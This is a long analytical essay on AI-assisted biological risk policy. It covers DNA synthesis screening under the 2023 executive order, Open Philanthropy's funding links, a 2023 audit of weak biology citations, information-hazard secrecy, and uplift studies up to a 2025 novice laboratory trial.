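The executive order adopted Alstott's aims on biology but could not go as far as he wanted. He asked the government to require companies that sell custom DNA or RNA to screen each purchase, checking it for dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The White House instead told federal agencies to make their research grants conditional on buying from companies that screen. Alstott had also wanted checks at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, but Section 4 of the order doesn't mention them.

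This left a gap in the area that worried Alstott. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* pointed out that a funding condition covers most biological research but not a malicious individual without a federal grant. A seller that starts screening to keep its university customers may well screen all its orders, but an attacker could look for a seller that doesn't screen. CSET thought closing the gap would take a law.

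In other respects the order went beyond Alstott's testimony on biology. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The lower threshold applied to specialised tools that analyse or design biological molecules, not to ordinary chatbots. The order also named biosecurity and cybersecurity as focuses for new federal benchmarks and commissioned two reports on how AI might affect biological threats. RAND could have suggested some of this privately, but so could other advisers. Anthropic and Gryphon had both briefed officials on biology earlier that year.

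Cruz wrote as the committee's senior Republican, less than eight weeks before a presidential election. He described the order as a way for the government to control speech and was not trying to work out where its biology provisions came from. He attacked Vice President Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate, and asked informants to write to a Republican whistleblower address. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although the group's money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. His letter is useful for its references to other reporting, but its claim about the six recommendations is too strong.

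### Screening before the AI order

The idea of screening synthetic DNA orders was already old by 2023. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most commercial sellers had already joined an industry group whose members commit to screening. According to CSET, biosecurity experts, including the government's advisory board, had been recommending compulsory screening for decades. CSET gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy and welcomed the executive order, so its praise is not independent, but the dates of the official guidance are public.

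CSET thought readers might be surprised to find DNA screening in an order about AI. The order's justification was that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic genetic material. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) the following April, and the White House presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. The framework also covered benchtop synthesis machines, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

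RAND and its allies seem to have helped attach screening, which was already accepted as sensible, to a policy that was moving quickly because of AI. Other parts of the network, including NTI and Esvelt's SecureDNA, wanted the same thing. Without the network, the health department's guidance would probably have remained in place and stayed voluntary for longer.

Screening of synthetic DNA also outlasted the order in some form. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but an order he signed that May told agencies to revise or replace the screening framework.

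The duty to report biology tests is harder to trace to RAND. In his testimony, Alstott called for assessments of national security threats in general and did not ask for a report on biological weapons. The order could have encouraged more developers to test for biological risk, but it came after Anthropic's work with Gryphon and the voluntary commitments of July 2023, so it can't have prompted the first tests. It also required companies to report only the biology tests they had chosen to run.

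### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Critics of the network also saw a financial motive. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Politico listed several other connections as of October 2023:

- Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
- Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees the company.
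- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive.
- Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before.

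Muehlhauser is the most direct link to RAND. According to the grant pages, he recommended both of the AI programme's 2023 gifts. He was a director of an AI company while advising on large gifts to RAND, which was helping the government decide what AI companies should report. RAND's chief executive became a trustee of the same company.

The people involved denied that money influenced them. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz said he had invested to promote safety and that all returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

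These replies address the suspicion of personal profit fairly well, but not loyalty to friends, or the fact that a philanthropist who gives away his returns still has more to give if the company does well. Donating the stake doesn't change that, because the charity, and perhaps the causes it supports, now benefits when Anthropic grows.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said worries about catastrophe might protect the market position of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic by leading to a licensing system that only some companies could afford to comply with. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those firms and leave smaller developers alone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners", although Altman had asked Congress for them.

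Raji's argument is plausible for licensing, which Alstott and Matheny both supported, but the order did not create any licences. The argument is much less convincing for biology. An AI company gains no obvious advantage when a DNA supplier has to check its customers, and Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to reach the threshold for reporting tests. Anthropic might gain indirectly if officials come to believe that any model able to give biological advice needs expensive safeguards. Companies that publish their model weights would find it hardest to comply, since users can remove the safeguards.

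### What the focus on catastrophe might crowd out

Raji also objected more broadly that lawmakers would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation, copyright violations and loss of privacy. She called the attention to speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the emphasis on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would deal with AI only once before losing interest, which would make choosing the wrong subject a serious mistake.

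Hiday replied for RAND that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. This is true of a large research organisation, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which has less time. The order offers some support for RAND's view because, along with its biology provisions, it included work on labelling AI-generated content and on preventing AI-made sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. But a bill that has to win votes usually has to leave out more than an executive order, which can be very long.

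Much of this criticism was about AI systems escaping human control. Biology is a somewhat different case, because the fear is that a person would use a chatbot to plan an attack, and terrorists had tried to use biological weapons before chatbots existed. But Venkatasubramanian also asked "what is the basis for these claims?" and how likely they were to come true. Those questions also apply to Alstott's claim that existing models could already help attackers.

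### RAND tests the claim

RAND published its own test in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Small teams played attackers and spent several weeks planning a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams could use only the internet, while others could also use a large language model. Experts then scored how viable each plan was. The scores showed no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made without one.

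The study had few teams, so it could have missed a modest effect, as could OpenAI's trial with Gryphon in the same month. It also tested planning rather than laboratory work, and it used models from 2023. Even so, it was more informative than the uncontrolled exercises by Anthropic and Esvelt's group in 2023, because it compared AI with the internet. The researchers did not claim that AI would remain harmless, and they recommended monitoring the development of later models.

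The result doesn't strictly contradict Alstott, because a model can be "capable of assisting" an attacker and still be no more useful than a search engine. But a senator who heard his testimony would probably have thought he meant that AI had made attacks easier, and four months later his own organisation did not find that effect.

The study is also evidence against the idea that the network only pays for alarming findings. By the time it came out, Open Philanthropy had promised RAND as much as $30 million, including the biosecurity gift. RAND could easily have left a disappointing result unpublished, or delayed it until newer models gave a more worrying one. Instead, it published the study under its own name within three months of the executive order, though the result did nothing to strengthen the case for the biology provisions. Open Philanthropy continued to give RAND money in 2024 and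 2025.

RAND researchers later expressed more concern. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who had not written the 2024 study, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models had become dangerous and that existing safety assessments underestimated the danger. They mainly disagreed with people who think the need for tacit knowledge protects us. Brent and McKelvey argued that much of the skill an attacker needs can be put into words, so models can pass it on. They cited people who had completed technically difficult projects without formal training, and their own conversations with recent models, which they judged able to give useful guidance.

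This is a direct reply to sceptics such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The models had improved since 2023, so there was good reason to look again. But Brent and McKelvey had weaker evidence for their conclusion than the 2024 study did. They knew enough biology to ask good questions and recognise good answers, and they had no comparison group of novices working without a model. Giving the 2025 paper more weight because it is newer means relying on the improvement in the models and the judgement of two experts. Neither publication could show whether practical skill is still the bottleneck, because neither involved laboratory work.

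## The 2023 audit of who funded the evidence

Nearly three months before RAND published its 2024 study, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asked what evidence there was that chatbots help attackers. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in one policy paper, looked at who had funded the cited work, and concluded that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence". The essay is the most detailed statement of the charge that the network funds warnings and then cites them. Several people whose work it criticised replied.

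The policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and had more than twenty authors. It argues that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, at least at first, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. Its examples of misuse include biological weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and fraud.

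1a3orn treated the paper as a fair sample because many people in AI policy had praised it. But a reader pointed out that the four people 1a3orn linked to were all co-authors, and one of them said they had only expressed pleasure at contributing. The audit therefore gives much more evidence about one paper's biology citations than about how common the problem was.

### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn's first test is whether a model offers something that people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopaedia explains it too. The second test is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. Textbooks cover atomic physics, but a would-be bomb-maker still needs refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting the textbooks. If lack of knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological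 weapon, a chatbot could remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty.

Some readers thought the first test too strict. Anyone can learn to build a website from free material online, but asking a chatbot is much quicker, and small inconveniences put people off. The test allows for this, since a substitute counts only if it is available with little inconvenience. But nobody knew how much inconvenience it takes to deter an attacker.

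The second test has a different weakness, which is that 1a3orn's percentages treat difficulties as if they add up. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply:

chance of success = chance of getting the knowledge × chance of managing everything else

Suppose a group has a 1 in 10 chance of learning what it needs and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing the rest. A perfect tutor would raise its overall chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Almost all the difficulty would remain, as 1a3orn says, but the risk would be ten times higher. How much that matters depends on how many groups try and whether the chance of managing the rest is 1 in 1,000 or much closer to zero.

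1a3orn also wanted policy papers to weigh the risk against what open models could do for medicine. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, so 1a3orn argued that faster cures for several cancers could be worth even a hundred such attacks. A member of the hackathon team described earlier replied that anthrax was the wrong comparison because a single release of a transmissible virus could start a pandemic, and added that a model good enough to speed up cancer research would probably help with harmful biology too. This is a fair objection, since 1a3orn was counting the benefits of future models but judging the danger mostly by current ones.

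### How several documents led back to one exercise

The citations fell into three groups. The first was background, including two papers on software agents that carry out chemistry. In one of them, GPT-4 used 17 tools designed by experts, which makes it hard to say what the model itself contributed.

The second group came from AI companies. Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but the only matching passage 1a3orn found in OpenAI's documentation was about compounds already publicly available online. 1a3orn thought the best evidence was Anthropic's account of its red-teaming and Dario Amodei's testimony to Congress. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence", but nobody outside Anthropic could see the data.

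In their policy paper, Seger and colleagues also made Anthropic's findings sound stronger than they were. They wrote in one section that red-teaming of Claude 2 found "significant potential for biosecurity risks", but quoted Anthropic's qualification that the effects were likely small at the time only in a different section. Even a reader who defended the paper thought the first statement was somewhat misleading.

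The third group was the research that might have settled the matter. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the trail went like this:

1. Seger and colleagues say that future models could make it easier for non-experts to get hold of biological weapons. They cite *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, an overview that contains no experiments.
2. The overview makes four arguments about language models. One of them mainly points to the MIT classroom exercise that Soice and colleagues described, which had no control group.
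3. Seger and colleagues also cite the classroom exercise directly, once for the claim that models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research and once in their recommendations.
4. They also cite *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a statement from a meeting that the think tank Helena convened. It relies mostly on government documents, but it cites the classroom exercise as well.

The Center for AI Safety, which was not part of this trail, cited the same exercise in a paper on catastrophic risks. All these documents were largely repeating one afternoon's work by students, but someone who read them all would think that several groups had reached the same conclusion.

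The caveats also disappeared as the claims were repeated. Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative classroom exercise. The overview said it "remains an open question" how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics, and described the risks as still largely speculative. But the Center for AI Safety stated flatly that AI systems "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism".

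To check whether the policy paper's sources were unusually weak, 1a3orn also read the newer hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues, which had no search-engine control either. Gopal and colleagues argued that language models are dangerous because they simplify information and gather it in one place. 1a3orn rewrote that passage with "Google search" in place of language models, and it read just as well, though few people would ban search engines because of it. The parody shows that it isn't enough to argue that chatbots make information easier to find and understand without measuring how much easier, though it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless.

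1a3orn also criticized that paper over its training data. The team had trained its altered model on published virology papers, and critics asked whether the model's answers came from those papers rather than from its original training. In a revised version dated 1 November 2023, the team said the extra training had made practically no difference, but reported no experiment comparing the model with and without it.

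### What the grants show

1a3orn then added up what Open Philanthropy had given to the organisations and people behind these documents:

| Recipient | Connection to the classroom exercise | Funding, by 1a3orn's count |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Published the policy paper that cites it | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Published the separate paper that cites it | At least $4 million |
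| SecureBio | Employed two of its authors | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Published the meeting statement that cites it | $500,000 |
| Author of *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* | Wrote the overview that cites it | $77,000 |

These sums come to about $11 million, though two of them are minimums. They do not support 1a3orn's total of "at least tens of millions". The SecureBio figure matches its grant for research on risks from advanced biotechnology.

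Most of this money had little to do with chatbots and biology. GovAI's funding covered years of work on AI governance, and biology takes up only a small part of the policy paper. Open Philanthropy supported nearly everyone in the chain, so these documents shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another, but the figures are not evidence that it ordered any of them.

Seger and colleagues warned of a similar problem with AI companies, which might choose "friendly" outside assessors who share the companies' concerns or whose financial interests compromise their independence. The same warning could apply to a charitable funder.

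### Honest error or research bought for a purpose

1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models increase the risk, but an oversight left the experiments it funded without a control group, so they couldn't answer the question. Policy writers then overstated the results, but nobody meant to mislead anyone. In the second, Open Philanthropy wanted, and got, research just good enough to go in a footnote in support of a ban that the policy writers already favoured. 1a3orn accepted that the truth could lie somewhere in between.

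The audited paper did not call for a ban on existing models, although the second explanation assumes that the policy papers called for a ban. Seger and colleagues recommended careful risk assessments, alternatives such as gradual release, and government enforcement where the stakes are high enough. They write in a footnote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and they make no prediction about the next generation.

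1a3orn replied that the footnote contradicted the rest of the paper. The main text says it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks, and its detailed proposals for standards and enforcement would make little sense if the danger were remote. This is a good criticism, since the paper is vague about when the danger will arrive. But 1a3orn's summary of the paper's proposals, "ban powerful open source LLMs", is still too strong.

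A stronger candidate was the hackathon paper, which proposed that developers should be liable for catastrophes and insure against them. 1a3orn thought compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, because a similar rule in 1995 would have ended nearly all open-source software. Another reader thought insurance could be cheap if insurers judged the risk to be low. The discussion also included a prediction that the United States might well ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk, but no such ban followed.

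Someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said that the funder had only once asked it to study something specific, a set of case studies on standards for Holden Karnofsky. Some of the organisation's grants were for specific projects, but it had proposed those projects itself. This is one person's experience, and applicants may still propose what they think a funder will like, though this person hadn't seen that happen.

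Open Philanthropy also funded institutions where people doubted AI's importance to biological risk. In the essay, 1a3orn praised a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that turning knowledge into a working weapon is a far bigger obstacle than getting the knowledge. The same grantee pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded that institute. The money went to the institute rather than to this paper, so it shows tolerance of doubt more than support for it. The RAND study is better evidence, because after it came out it was no longer fair to say, as 1a3orn had, that the funded research would always give the same answer.

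The first explanation doesn't quite fit either, because the hackathon team had left out a search-engine control deliberately, not through an oversight.

### How shared beliefs could produce the same pattern

The sceptical paper's reception suggests a third explanation. 1a3orn found no mention of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website, while the classroom exercise was widely mentioned. Money cannot explain the difference if Open Philanthropy was supporting both institutions. The grantee thought the pattern had more to do with what interests the AI safety community than with funders.

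Another reader thought that the people running biology tests had probably become convinced of the danger for other reasons and were using tests that showed little either way. A different reader said that AI safety researchers had deferred to headline results because biology was outside their field, and admitted having done some of this personally. People who already believe a claim do not check its footnotes carefully, so if enough of them write papers, a weak study can become a standard reference without anyone telling them to cite it.

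Shared belief also explains other parts of the record better than the idea that funders bought experts' opinions. Anthropic reached similar conclusions through its own safety programme. Michael Montague at the Johns Hopkins center expressed scepticism publicly, which would be hard to explain if money determined opinions.

Open Philanthropy still bears some responsibility under this explanation, because its early scholarships had favoured people who shared its concern about catastrophes. It could also have required a control group in any experiment with people that it funded. That would have cost little compared with the sums in the table.

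The replies did not refute most of 1a3orn's factual findings. A co-author of the policy paper accepted that some criticism of its biology sources and of how strongly it had put the case was valid. A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that the models of the time increased the risk. The hackathon team was considering adding a search-engine group after the event. People mostly disputed the motive and whether the policy paper's argument needed evidence about current models at all.

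### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded their work, gave another reason why the public evidence looked so thin. People who work on biological risk often have information they think would be dangerous to share. A paper that gave a realistic route to a pandemic virus might persuade somebody to try it. Specialists therefore base their views partly on evidence they can't publish.

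This could produce what 1a3orn found. A private example convinces an expert, who then states the conclusion in public without the example. Policy writers need something to cite, so they use whatever harmless study is available. An outsider looks up the study, finds it weak, and is told that the real reasons are secret. Those reasons may be good, but, as the SecureBio employee conceded, an expert who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong, and hardly anyone else could notice the mistake.

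The secrecy predates chatbots. In the 2018 *Open Philanthropy Project update on biosecurity*, Zabel described a document she very much wanted to share with a potential ally. She thought the person was smart and the downsides minimal, but one of her key advisers disagreed, so she would not share it unless the adviser changed their mind.

Her reason was the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When many well-meaning people can each publish something harmful, it takes only one bad judgement for it to get out. If n people decide independently and each has a probability p of wrongly publishing, then:

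chance that it gets out = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 people each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 64%. Zabel proposed giving weight to the most cautious person, because otherwise everyone is only as safe as the least cautious. But this means one overcautious adviser can keep a harmless document secret indefinitely. Zabel warned that too much caution makes it hard to recruit people and hard for them to understand what they should prioritise.

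The underlying concern is respectable. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, published in a risk-analysis journal, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that biology's existing security practices are badly suited to dangerous information. Their examples included published work on mousepox and H5N1 influenza. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a co-author, later worked at Open Philanthropy. But specialists disagree about how much information to share. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of 11 responses from biosecurity experts, one wants to disclose information only when absolutely necessary, while another wants to share it more widely, if responsibly.

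Secrecy also gives one funder's staff influence if they draw that line for many other people. In 2023 a researcher on an Open Philanthropy biosecurity scholarship complained that its staff were effectively the gatekeepers for all efforts to bring effective altruists into biosecurity. The researcher wrote that the staff were more cautious than some other experts and had too little time to explain their reasoning one to one. Newcomers therefore copied their conclusions and focused on a short list of approved projects. People advocating policies couldn't fully explain why they wanted them, which was already making outsiders suspicious.

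The complaint was about the effective altruism part of biosecurity, which is a small part of the field. The head of another funder's biosecurity programme replied that much of the secrecy had more ordinary causes, such as lack of time and the need to protect relationships with donors. This seems likely, and it means funders could explain much more without revealing anything dangerous.

In an essay for effective altruists, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote that the most frustrating part is when someone ends a discussion by crying "Info hazard!" and nobody can explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too.

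1a3orn answered that secrecy should raise the standard for everything that is public. Anyone who wants laws passed because of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. In practice, they would have to set out a full account of the risk, say in advance what would count against it, pay trusted critics to work on joint studies, and keep policy proposals out of papers that report preliminary experiments.

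The SecureBio employee liked these suggestions but doubted that secret evidence was so unusual, since governments already base laws about spying and nuclear weapons partly on intelligence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because intelligence agencies answer to officials who can inspect their evidence, while nobody had a duty to inspect the private evidence of a nonprofit or its funder. A philosopher sceptical of the larger risk estimates says effective altruists refused when he suggested they take their concerns to a leading health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Gryphon did brief officials, but those officials heard the evidence from the people who had produced it.

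Secrecy also covers less of the argument than either side sometimes implied. The SecureBio employee broke the case for liability into four steps:

1. Models without safeguards will soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests, if they don't already.
2. Good safeguards could make the finished models fail those tests again.
3. Publishing the weights lets people remove the safeguards.
4. Making developers liable would encourage them to find safeguards that people can't remove, and to estimate the risk properly before releasing weights.

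Only the first step depended on information that would be dangerous to publish, and the employee thought better studies could test even that step fairly safely. Researchers can report how many people in each group of a trial succeeded without revealing what the participants learned. The strongest reply to 1a3orn's complaint was therefore to run the missing experiments, which secrecy did not prevent.

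### A sceptical review with its own interests

By the end of 2024 there were a few more studies to assess. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence on whether chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools (AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences) could help attackers design something more harmful. They concluded that available models of either kind did not pose an immediate risk.

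For chatbots, they compared four studies:

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

The only study without an internet-only group was also the most alarming, which supports 1a3orn's main complaint. Gryphon Scientific was involved in the other three, which had reassuring results. It is therefore hard to accuse Gryphon of always finding danger, but those three results are not very independent of one another.

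Peppin and colleagues slightly overstated the opposite case. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found no significant increase, although their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They also treated the lack of significant results as a sign that there was no meaningful effect, but the studies were too small to establish that.

Peppin and colleagues relied on different evidence for biological tools. Researchers trying to design drugs had found that protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model, often worked less well than structures measured in a laboratory. Useful biological data is also expensive and often proprietary, so Peppin and colleagues expected progress to be slower and harder to predict than in other areas of AI. Even so, they wanted safety researchers to focus more on models with specialised biological abilities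 and less on general-purpose ones.

They also noticed that AI safety papers on biology and the older literature on managing biological risks rarely cite each other. This is a milder version of 1a3orn's finding, and it doesn't depend on who funded whom. Writers who mostly cite one another can all make the same mistake, and the specialists most likely to correct it may never read their papers.

The review's authors had interests too. Three of them, including the first and last authors, worked for the AI developer Cohere or its research arm, and a fourth worked for Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. Both companies could save money if governments and customers worried less about biological misuse. The other authors came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The review's main criticisms are easy to check against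 the studies. It would be inconsistent to discount SecureBio's warnings because of Open Philanthropy's money while ignoring Cohere's interest in reassuring people. The two camps also had some contact. Peppin and colleagues thank Markus Anderljung and Richard Moulange, who had both co-written the policy paper that 1a3orn audited, for comments.

The review's reassurance about current models is out of date. The chatbot studies that name their models tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, FreedomGPT and Claude 3, which newer models have far surpassed. The review also cites OpenAI's equally dated finding that its o1 models posed limited risk. OpenAI said o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. Within a year of the review, Anthropic and OpenAI were applying stricter biological safeguards to newer models. The evidence about biological tools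 is also from 2024 or earlier and needs the same caution.

Peppin and colleagues were closer to the GovAI paper in their assessment of existing models than the argument over open models suggests. In that paper, Seger and colleagues had also written that capabilities arguably did not yet pass the threshold for the most extreme risks. The two groups disagreed about what to do before better evidence arrives. Seger and colleagues wanted precautions against the next generation of models because a model can't be withdrawn once it is published. Peppin and colleagues thought policymakers should first establish more precisely how harm would happen, and they quoted Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Better data would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because part of it is about whether acting too early or too late would be the worse mistake.

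The review's advice on method has held up much better. Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to use proper comparison groups and to study the whole sequence from intention to release, including access to materials, practical skill and laboratories. They knew of no experiment that connected a chatbot's information to any later stage of that sequence.

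## The 2025 laboratory trial and the 2025 expert forecast

When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024, nobody had published a large test of whether a chatbot's advice helps people in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran one in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people finished the tasks.

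Other hands-on studies had been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a small pilot that made a similar comparison with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, half of them studying biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They came to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups. They then worked alone and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

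The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The model group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

Hong and colleagues registered the main measure, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. They lowered one pass mark after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have done it to favour either side. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

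The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers:

| Task | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
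| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### Why four against five settles so little

The last row of the table represents nine people, four in the model group and five in the internet group. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

So few people finished because they had to pass every core task:

chance of finishing = chance of passing the first task × chance that those people pass the second × chance that those people pass the third

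If the tasks had been unrelated, only about 1% of the internet group would have finished. The actual figure was higher because capable people tended to pass several tasks, and because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. With only five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the trial's own test to call the difference significant. If language models really doubled the success rate, there would be about ten successes in the model group, and the trial would usually miss the effect. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36%, and of detecting a tripling at 73%. (When success is this rare, the odds are close to the success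 rate.)

The researchers also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices pass a task with the internet alone, about 28% would pass with a language model, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

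A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and 1 lies well inside the interval. The statistical model still gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1, which suggests some benefit. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their main one, so its result is less trustworthy than one from a planned analysis.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, in which the group with language models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% passed with language models and 62.5% without, a difference significant by itself (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used in its trial with Gryphon, would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

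The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will usually be ahead on the next few steps too.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices in mid-2025, but leaves open whether the models helped moderately or not at all.

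### What novices did with the models

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on SecureBio's virology test, VCT. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that they were missing out.

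Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help a model identify mistakes. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do significantly better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

This supports the objection that a high VCT score does not show uplift, and gives some support to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others who stress practical skill. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. At least some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up from videos than specialists assumed.

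The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The virus was also easier to produce than influenza. However, a determined attacker could spend more than 156 hours and get help from other people.

By October 2026, several newer generations of models had replaced the ones in the trial, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The result is therefore a baseline for later studies but can't show that current models are safe.

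### Who paid for the trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), which published reflections on it by Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. Open Philanthropy is not listed as a funder. Sentinel Bio pools money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and says these donors have no influence over its research or grants.

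Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its ten-member advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design, but the board authorised publication, so these two funders had some say in whether the results came out. Their differing interests offer some protection against bias in that decision. The Forum's member companies might prefer evidence that their models are harmless, while a biosecurity funder has more reason to exist if the models are dangerous.

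Many of the people who worked on the trial came from the network. Righetti had earlier written *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, and thanked two future co-authors of the trial in it. Staff from SecureBio, RAND and six AI developers helped with the trial. The Anthropic staff included Anjali Gopal, lead author of the 2023 hackathon paper. Jasper Götting of SecureBio and Lennart Justen, another author of the hackathon paper, sat on the committee that checked which participants had attended enough sessions.

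These people helped run the kind of experiment that 1a3orn had accused the network of avoiding. They had expected the models to double the success rate, and their colleagues published a result that fell short of that. Like RAND's 2024 study, this counts against the idea that the network produces only alarming findings.

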